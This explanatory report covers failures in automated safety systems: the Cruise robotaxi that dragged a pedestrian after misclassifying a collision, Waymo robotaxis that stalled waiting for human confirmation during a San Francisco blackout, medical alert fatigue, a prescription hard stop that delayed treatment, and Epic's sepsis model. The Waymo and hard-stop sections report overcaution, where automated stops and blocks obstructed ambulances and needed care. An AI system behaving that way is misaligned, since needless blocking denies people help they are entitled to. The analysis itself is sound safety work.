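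Part of the safety system helped the pedestrian. The robotaxi could not reliably identify the object in front of it, but it treated the object as a possible person and braked hard. If the car had then remained stopped, its response to the collision would have been reasonable.

### Why the car moved again

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Like the Uber crash in Tempe, it resulted mainly from a functional insufficiency, although an error in the robotaxi's map also contributed.

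The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. As she tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof, the tracking became intermittent, and the software last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Cruise's software, like Uber's, lost track of where a pedestrian had been. Koopman argues that the software in effect forgot a person whom another car had just hit a few feet away.

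The software's failure to locate the pedestrian affected what the car did after the impact. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the software used the positions it had recorded for nearby objects just before the impact. By then she was so close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser pulses. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose the outermost lane stop. It also failed to recognise her as a person, but Exponent concluded that this did not affect its response after the impact, because it treated any unidentified object as a possible pedestrian.

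A camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs while she was under the car, but it neither identified nor tracked them.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, with only a bicycle lane to its right, so it should not have had to move to make an outermost lane stop. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not treat the car's position as an acceptable place to stop. The dragging probably required both this error and the misclassified impact. With a correct map, the car would not have needed to move, and if the software had classified the impact correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop. The misclassified impact is the more serious error, because in any other lane the car would have set off even with a perfect map. Koopman adds that map errors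 are inevitable and that the software should be able to cope with them.

Cruise also had remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona who answered the cars' requests for help but did not drive them or watch them continuously. The robotaxi contacted them within seconds of the crash but did not wait for an answer. It had started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped, and it was already pulling over when they connected. In notes from Cruise's internal review, one contractor recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, could not interview the contractors to verify this. If the recollection is accurate, a person would have needed only a few seconds to tell that the car should stay still.

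Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover in response to complaints about its cars blocking roads. He would have made the car wait for a person's approval before moving after any crash that might have injured someone. A stationary car risks being hit from behind, but that risk is small over several seconds on a street with a 25 mph limit, so Cruise's car, unlike Uber's, had time to wait.

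### Why the car stopped after 20 feet

The robotaxi never detected that it was dragging a person. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip, and at 3.8 seconds the traction control, which limits wheelspin, activated. The left rear wheel's rotation also differed from that of the other wheels. By 5.8 seconds the difference was large enough for the software to put the car into a degraded state, in which it lost some of its ability to drive. Exponent says this triggered an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that Cruise's description of the state specifies gradual slowing, which fits the three seconds the car took to stop.

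The software engineer Dan Luu, in his notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, says the car's software registered a wheel speed sensor failure. This was an error, since the wheels really were turning at different speeds, but it probably prevented worse injuries by ending the manoeuvre early. If the software could have told a slipping wheel from a broken sensor, the car might have kept driving.

### Whether the first impact was avoidable

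Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Koopman agrees about the dragging, but the two disagree about whether the robotaxi could reasonably have avoided hitting the pedestrian.

Exponent calculated that the car had to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to stop in time, which was when the pedestrian landed in its lane. People take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so a driver who waited until she landed would have hit her. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had 2.9 seconds, but people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking to a stop would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided her, but accepted that some drivers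 would have braked.

Exponent's comparison slightly underestimates human drivers. The car took 2.9 seconds to reach her at roughly constant speed, but a braking car would have taken longer to cover the same distance. By Exponent's deadline, a driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision in 2 seconds would have braked just in time, 0.9 seconds before the impact, while one who took 2.2 seconds would have been too late. Exponent's conclusion therefore holds for most drivers, but the fastest might have stopped.

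By the same figures, the robotaxi's software could have taken up to 2.1 seconds to respond to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and still braked in time. That is harder to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the robotaxi's impact with her "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first collision. Cruise went further than Exponent, its consultant, and said in its announcement of the findings that the car "unavoidably struck her".

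Koopman identifies several chances to avoid or soften the impact. While the pedestrian was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed. His reading is disputable because the law also allows "any other action" necessary to safeguard the pedestrian, but slowing down would still have given the car more time.

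At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. Braking at that point would have been hard to justify as a general rule, because paths like these cross constantly in a city and one party usually gives way. A car that braked every time would often brake unnecessarily. After the Nissan hit her, there was no longer any doubt about a collision, but the robotaxi still sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph before it braked.

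After the pedestrian landed in its lane, the car took about half a second to command hard braking. Koopman accepts that some delay may be unavoidable and that faster reactions can mean more false activations, but a slightly quicker response would probably have reduced the pedestrian's injuries. Exponent agrees that earlier braking could have made the impact less severe, though it did not calculate by how much.

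Cruise's staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that a car could quite foreseeably throw a pedestrian into the next lane. Designers can make the car slow down whenever someone is hit nearby, without having to predict exactly where that person will land.

He also objects that Exponent keeps changing the standard it judges the car by. It accepts the car's acceleration toward a pedestrian because the software was confident she would be out of the way, which treats the car as a highly capable machine. When it assesses the impact, it asks what a human could have done at night with a limited view and ordinary reactions. Companies promote robotaxis partly by saying that they see more and react faster than people, so slow human reactions are a weak defence.

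The comparison with human drivers is still useful for judging whether replacing a driver with this robotaxi made the first impact more likely. It does not settle whether the design was good enough, because a machine that could have avoided the impact should not be excused just because most people could not. Koopman has the better case on that question, at least for the time after the Nissan's collision. He relied on the same partly redacted reports as everyone else outside Cruise, and he advises readers to assume that the reports present the company favourably.

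### What the recall changed

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, after accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. Two days later, Cruise paused its remaining driverless cars, and on November 2 it filed a recall of the software. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units and estimates that all of them had the defect.

The recall concerned the collision detection subsystem, which decides whether a car should pull over or stay still after a crash (IoT World Today, *Cruise Recalls, Updates Its Self-Driving Cars After Accident*). NHTSA said that extra movement after a crash could worsen an injury or cause another collision. Cruise sent new software over the air to its supervised test cars and promised to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to service.

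Cruise said that with the update, the robotaxi would have remained stationary on October 2. That would have prevented the dragging. But the claim covers only one crash and does not extend to whether the car would have tracked the pedestrian better or braked sooner.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports that Cruise had stopped operating by the time the US regulator closed its investigation in January 2025. There is therefore no evidence from driverless service of how well the new software handled other collisions, or how often it would have left a car stopped in traffic when pulling over was safer.

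### What the usual measures would have recorded

A tally of collisions would count October 2 as one crash with one injured pedestrian, even if the robotaxi had stayed still after hitting her. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which caused injuries. It noted that the vehicle "took avoiding action" in all five. On October 2, that action had slowed the car by only 0.5 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

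The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that grounding was not justified, given the cars' overall driving and safety records. Those records covered more than five million miles, but they were poor evidence about software that acts only after a collision. Even NHTSA's later count included only five collisions with pedestrians in which the software's behaviour could be observed.

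Counting how often cars reached a minimal risk condition would also have missed the harm, because the robotaxi ended in a stable stop. A measure of completed pullovers would have recorded a failure, but only because the apparent wheel fault cut the manoeuvre short. If the car had driven the full 100 feet and parked at the kerb, the pullover would have counted as a success despite dragging the pedestrian five times as far.

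## Fleets that stop and wait for human confirmation

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had more robotaxis stop to request human confirmation than its staff could answer, and the cars blocked streets by staying still when they should have moved. Cruise's robotaxi had made the opposite error two years earlier, when it injured a pedestrian by moving.

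### Stopping and asking for help

An automated car that cannot work out what to do usually slows down or stops. This lowers its own risk of a crash, but other road users then have to get around it. They can do that on a wide, quiet road, but on a narrow street the stopped car may hold up a bus or an ambulance, and several stopped cars can trap each other.

Companies use remote assistance to keep these stops short. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the driving software sends a specific request, and a person replies with an answer that the software can use or reject. The signal typically takes 0.15 seconds to reach a US centre and 0.25 seconds to reach one abroad, so a car that waits for minutes is mostly waiting for a person to become free.

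In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

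One remote worker for every 43 cars is enough only if cars seldom need help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether 70 people are enough even on an ordinary day. They also cannot tell how often remote staff give cars the wrong answer, as one did when a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus.

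### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout began with a fire at a substation and affected nearly a third of the city. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. It sometimes also requests confirmation that the car can safely proceed, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

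The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city's response, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and with the mayor's text messages, which appear in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars start to encounter dark signals, at first with little trouble |
| 2:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
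| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:46 | The mayor, Daniel Lurie, texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
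| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports about stopped cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 | Waymo's co-chief executive tells Lurie that "all locations are clear" |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company also logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more as needing outside help. Waymo cautions that some were ordinary traffic delays and that not all happened at dark signals. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

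Accounts of a March 2026 hearing at City Hall disagree about what was counted. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* describes 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, while the county transportation authority, SFCTA, says that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 instances. Both figures probably come from Waymo's percentage, since 4 percent of 1,593 is just under 64. If so, the 63 include cars that had parked out of the way but leave out any car that blocked an intersection for ten minutes and then drove on. Waymo would presumably have counted that as one of its 7,000 successful crossings.

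City records list 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved more than one car. In seven, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes many more incidents went unrecorded because its staff were busy, but accepts that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

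### The calls to Waymo

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's co-chief executive directly.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, and it took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". The size of the December outage does not fully excuse the company, because the hotline had failed before. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers called five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

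The delays also came when the city most needed clear roads and free phone lines. Its 911 centre received about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58 percent more.

### Overload or lost connections

CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the 5G mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo blames the number of requests and does not mention the network. A complete network failure cannot be the main explanation, because the requests that overloaded the staff had to reach them. But the network may have failed in some places, cutting off some cars while others waited in the queue. Nobody has published connection records that would settle this.

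Soon after the blackout, law professor Bryant Walker Smith offered two other possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests might have worked poorly once there were too many. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff would have had to free those cars in the right order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

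Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the staff shortage, but Waymo had also designed the software to keep a car waiting, possibly in traffic, until somebody answered.

### A queue for 70 people

Staffing that looks generous can fail. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars, and each requests help once an hour on average, independently of the others. The staff receive an average of 50 requests a minute. If 70 people take 30 seconds over each request, they can clear 140 a minute. Chance alone would almost never produce more than 80 requests in a minute, so the company seems to have plenty of staff.

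Now suppose the power fails in a city where 800 of the cars are driving, and each of those cars starts requesting confirmation every five minutes. They send 160 requests a minute, and the other 2,200 still send about 37, for a total of roughly 200. The staff can still clear only 140, so the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes at that rate, 600 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 600 / 140, or about 4.3 minutes.

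The company had too few staff because its calculation treated the requests as independent. The blackout was a common cause of many requests, like the cold night that freezes every pressure line in a chemical plant. Hiring 30 more people would let the company keep up with 200 requests a minute, but if an outage affected twice as many cars, the company would need about 72 more people in addition to those 30.

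The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a car that is already waiting does not send new requests. Even if all 829 of Waymo's cars in the blackout had been waiting at once, 70 people taking 30 seconds per request could have answered them in six minutes. A staff shortage alone therefore explains stops of several minutes better than it explains a 40-minute delay to an ambulance. But if each answer took three minutes, clearing 829 requests would take more than half an hour. Poor queuing, lost connections or gridlock around the cars could also have prolonged the stops.

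### The software change and the Fourth of July

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. At the March hearing, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

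In the invented example, this would remove almost all of the extra requests faster than any realistic amount of hiring could. Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and now sorted problems by urgency. But SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

The change deals only with traffic signals that have lost power, and a map of power cuts does not help a car stuck in holiday traffic until its battery runs down. On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that some of the cars stalled, ran out of battery and needed towing.

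ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lurie said the manual overrides for emergency services reportedly "did not work as designed" that night. These overrides are supposed to let firefighters and police move a car themselves. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on lessons from its service. SFMTA's own transit service also had failures that evening, for which the agency apologised.

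### Obstructed emergency services elsewhere

In March 2026, a gunman in Austin, Texas, killed three people, and 14 others went to hospital. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car out of the way. The paper does not attribute any of the deaths to the delay.

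Tandon and colleagues sort publicly reported incidents by the part of the driving system that fell short:

- Perception, when the software does not recognise what is happening. Some automated cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines.
- Planning, when the software chooses a bad response. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
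- Control, when the car cannot carry out a suitable movement. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together on narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road.

Many of the incidents involve more than one of these types of failure. Tandon and colleagues selected them from news reports, hearings and other public records, so readers cannot infer from them how often each type occurs or how many crashes cautious stopping prevents. The categories describe individual cars, so they fit the blackout poorly. Waymo's software mostly recognised the dark signals and had a suitable rule for crossing the intersections, but the company ran short of people to approve the crossings.

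In a letter to developers dated July 8, 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. The cars had entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called the inability to detect and respond to these situations a "functional insufficiency", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

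### Leaving the stopped state

Regulations require an automated car to reach a minimal risk condition when it cannot continue, but they give little detail about what should happen next. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines this gap for privately owned cars. EU rules allow a fully automated car to resume driving only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1, an international standard for stopping manoeuvres, always requires human interaction before the car resumes.

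The operator has to choose between returning the car to traffic, leaving it where it is, and moving it slowly to a better place. A stopped car on a motorway may be hit from behind, but if the operator moves it, the connection may drop halfway and leave it somewhere worse. Other drivers may not expect a car that has been standing still to pull out. The operator may suddenly have to assess the situations of several cars at once from incomplete data, after hours with nothing to do.

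Kröger and Brettin suggest that perhaps a car should not drive where it can stop only in an unacceptable place. They based their analysis on a list of nearly 30 reasons for stopping and on brainstorming sessions with up to eight people, so it identifies problems but doesn't measure how common they are. They expect stopping a fleet to be harder than stopping one car, partly because the roadside may not have room for many cars. Requiring a person to release every car would also create a queue like Waymo's whenever one event stopped the whole fleet.

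It is debatable whether a robotaxi waiting in an intersection has reached a minimal risk condition. Smith wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for the term. He suggests that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should count as level 3 automation, which relies on a person to take over. Companies describe their robotaxis as level 4, which means the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help.

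### More staff or fewer requests

Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants companies to prove they could handle an earthquake. Both want companies to need extra permits once their fleets exceed a certain size, Cyprus Mail reports.

Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators* reports that Tesla, a Waymo competitor, has used the blackout to argue that its own combination of in-car drivers and remote operators is more reliable. A driver in the car can move it out of an ambulance's way, but using drivers avoids the problem of running a driverless service.

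William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that the weakness was the cars' dependence on people. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that regulators had created the problem by requiring one. His point about regulators is only partly convincing, because a rule that cars must have a connection does not require them to wait for permission at a dark signal, and Waymo says it set up those checks itself.

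For dark signals, Riggs otherwise has the stronger argument. The cars' software already included the rule for crossing, and Waymo chose to reduce confirmation requests after the blackout. Waymo has not published how often remote workers correctly told a car not to cross, which would settle the matter. The checks mostly added delay if staff approved nearly every request, but removing them could cause crashes if staff often stopped cars from pulling out in front of someone.

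A person's judgement would be more valuable after an earthquake than at a dark traffic signal, because the software has encountered fallen buildings, damaged roads and crowds on foot much less often. But the mobile network may also be down, so companies need to decide what a car will do if nobody answers. The wearable defibrillator treats a patient who does not press the button, whereas Waymo's cars kept waiting. A robotaxi could instead have a time limit, after which it cautiously leaves the intersection and parks. It would first have to check that nobody was underneath or in its path, which Cruise's car failed to do.

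People would still have to answer calls from dispatchers and collect cars that cannot move. Reducing routine requests would give them more time for both.

### Rules on access for emergency services

California's AB 1777, whose requirements began on July 1, 2026, lets emergency officials send robotaxi companies an electronic boundary around a scene that their cars must leave or avoid. During the blackout, San Francisco sent two messages asking companies to avoid the Grant Avenue fire. Twenty-one minutes after the first message, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo about a blocked road. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the March hearing, contrasted the roughly 50 minutes one dispatcher spent on the line with a legal limit of 30 seconds.

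The city cannot regulate robotaxis because California gives that power to state agencies. The Public Utilities Commission requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims the detailed data are confidential. Waymo first refused to release the total for December 20, then did so voluntarily. SFMTA says it still cannot see how long the stops lasted or whether they were near fire stations and transit lines. It wants the state to make companies disclose these details, write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and test the plans with local agencies. The request is reasonable because a plan that works for 100 cars may fail for 1,000.

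No federal standards cover remote assistance, according to Markey's office. In its July letter, NHTSA noted that human drivers who impede emergency services can face fines and even jail. The agency called on developers to fix the problem and planned to meet with them by the end of that month. On July 28, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders or driving through active crime scenes.

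## Alerts and hard stops that change what people do

Like a stranded robotaxi's request for confirmation, an alert has no effect until a person responds to it. A nurse may ignore a true alarm because most of the others were false. A doctor may obey a mistaken warning and withhold a drug the patient needs. A driver whose car steers itself may stop watching the road. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another, because making an alert harder to ignore also makes it harder to overrule when it is wrong.

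### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to disregard even important alerts because there are so many. It builds up over weeks, unlike the overload that the 737 MAX pilots faced when several alarms went off at once.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded the alarms from intensive care monitors at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. The team checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled abnormal heart rhythms, and 89 percent were false.

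Nurses do not have time to investigate every alarm at that rate, and they also learn how far to trust the monitor. In a laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If nurses did the same with a monitor whose alarms are true 11 percent of the time and could not tell true alarms from false ones, they would ignore 89 percent of real emergencies. In practice they can look at the patient, so they should miss far fewer.

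Doctors override most of the warnings they get from prescribing software. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found override rates between 49 and 96 percent. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, found that primary care clinicians accepted only 40 percent of 24,849 warnings about drug interactions. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode warnings most often and judged 68 percent of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as dangerously low blood pressure. An override rate is therefore a poor measure of harm, because it includes both appropriate and risky overrides.

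### A near-complete block on two drugs

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that doctors could not simply dismiss. It covered orders that would combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which strengthens warfarin's effect. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. A hard stop would refuse the order outright. According to Penn Medicine, the team used a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

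From August 2006 to February 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to the block or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, which set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57 percent) with the block and 20 of 148 (14 percent) without it.

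The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. Two needed warfarin and two needed the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom and colleagues, who published the trial in 2010, considered the delays clinically important, although Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients was harmed. The board had originally rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving half the clinicians without it would be unethical.

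The trial's main measure could not reveal this problem because it counted a desired response even when a doctor gave up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed. The researchers found the delays by monitoring patients separately.

Stopping the trial was reasonable, since a pharmacist can question an order without blocking it, and the university's hospitals kept using pharmacists' calls. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. But the trial was too small to show how much bleeding the block prevented, so the four delays do not prove that the block did more harm than good.

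Reports of such harm are rare. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported better outcomes too. Besides Strom's trial, the reviewers mention a hospital alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Wound infections then rose. A study that measured only prescribing would have missed both harms, so such harms may be more common than the review suggests.

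### Kidney-injury alerts at six hospitals

An alert that blocks nothing can still do harm by prompting needless treatment or distracting a doctor from something more urgent. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up about patients whose kidneys had suddenly become worse at filtering blood. About 15 percent of hospital patients develop this condition, but fewer than half of their records mention it. It causes no symptoms, but software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood.

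The trial randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to the alert or to usual care. In the alert group, the alert popped up whenever anyone who could order treatment opened the patient's record. Clinicians could silence it for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis. The alert linked to a list of low-risk tests but gave no advice about the individual patient.

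Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of the alert group had died, needed dialysis or suffered worse kidney injury, against 20.9 percent of the usual-care group. The relative risk was 1.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.13, so the alert had no detectable effect overall. It changed doctors' behaviour only slightly. For example, they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4 percent of patients in the alert group and 34.8 percent in the usual-care group.

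The number of deaths was also almost the same in the two groups, but the hospitals differed:

| Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with alert | Deaths with usual care | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching | 5,265 | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 |
| Two non-teaching | 765 | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 |
| All six | 6,030 | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | 1.00 |

### Whether the alerts caused deaths

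There are good reasons to take the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals seriously. If the alert had no effect there, chance would produce a difference this large only about three times in 1,000 (P = 0.003). The death rate with usual care matched the hospitals' rate from two years before the trial, so it was not unusually low. Before the alerts began at either non-teaching hospital, the researchers had also decided to look for differences between hospitals.

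But the researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, which gives many chances to find a pattern afterwards. A crude correction multiplies the P value by 15, giving 0.045, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also examined several outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely. When they adjusted for differences between the patients, the relative risk of death fell from 1.82 to 1.58.

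The researchers could not explain the deaths either. Extra fluids, medication, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not account for them. The alert might have distracted doctors, or small hospitals might have fewer safeguards against mistakes such as wrong doses, but the trial did not test these ideas.

Wilson and colleagues rightly call the subgroup results "hypothesis generating", but their statement that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect" is too strong. The trial still shows why safety monitors should examine each hospital's data separately. Its safety board reviewed the data four times without doing this, and therefore had little chance of noticing extra deaths at hospitals that treated 13 percent of the patients.

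Other studies do not clearly show that kidney alerts save lives. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies reported better outcomes, but randomised trials were less encouraging. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients in total and found no reduction in deaths. Kidney injuries worsened less often with alerts, but more patients received dialysis, which could mean overtreatment or timely care.

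More specific advice may work better. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested pop-ups that named which of a patient's drugs could damage the kidneys. Doctors stopped those drugs within a day for 61 percent of patients with the alert and 56 percent without it. About 23 percent of the alert group died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 25 percent of the others, but that difference could have been due to chance.

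### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. A hospital can set the software to alert staff when the score passes a threshold.

Researchers often judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a study of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, found 0.63. The model flagged 18 percent of patients but missed 67 percent of sepsis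 cases.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained the gap. Epic had defined sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so its model learned to predict what doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after doctors had acted. Other hospitals' tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

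Epic released a revised model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own patients' records. In February 2025 the company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the revised model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals run by Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston:

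| Test | Model | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | Original | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Original | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Revised | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, 2024 | Revised | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The revised model is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. At Michigan, which was also in the later test, 13 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, hardly more than in 2021. But the threshold was low enough to catch 60 percent of cases, up from 33 percent. The comparison is rough because the studies defined sepsis differently, but the revised model seems to find more cases at Michigan without its alerts being right much more often.

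Staff also receive repeated alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce their number but would not make them more accurate. The model also needs a blood count before it can give a reliable score in the first hour, and at Michigan 30 percent of sepsis cases met the definition too early for the model to give one.

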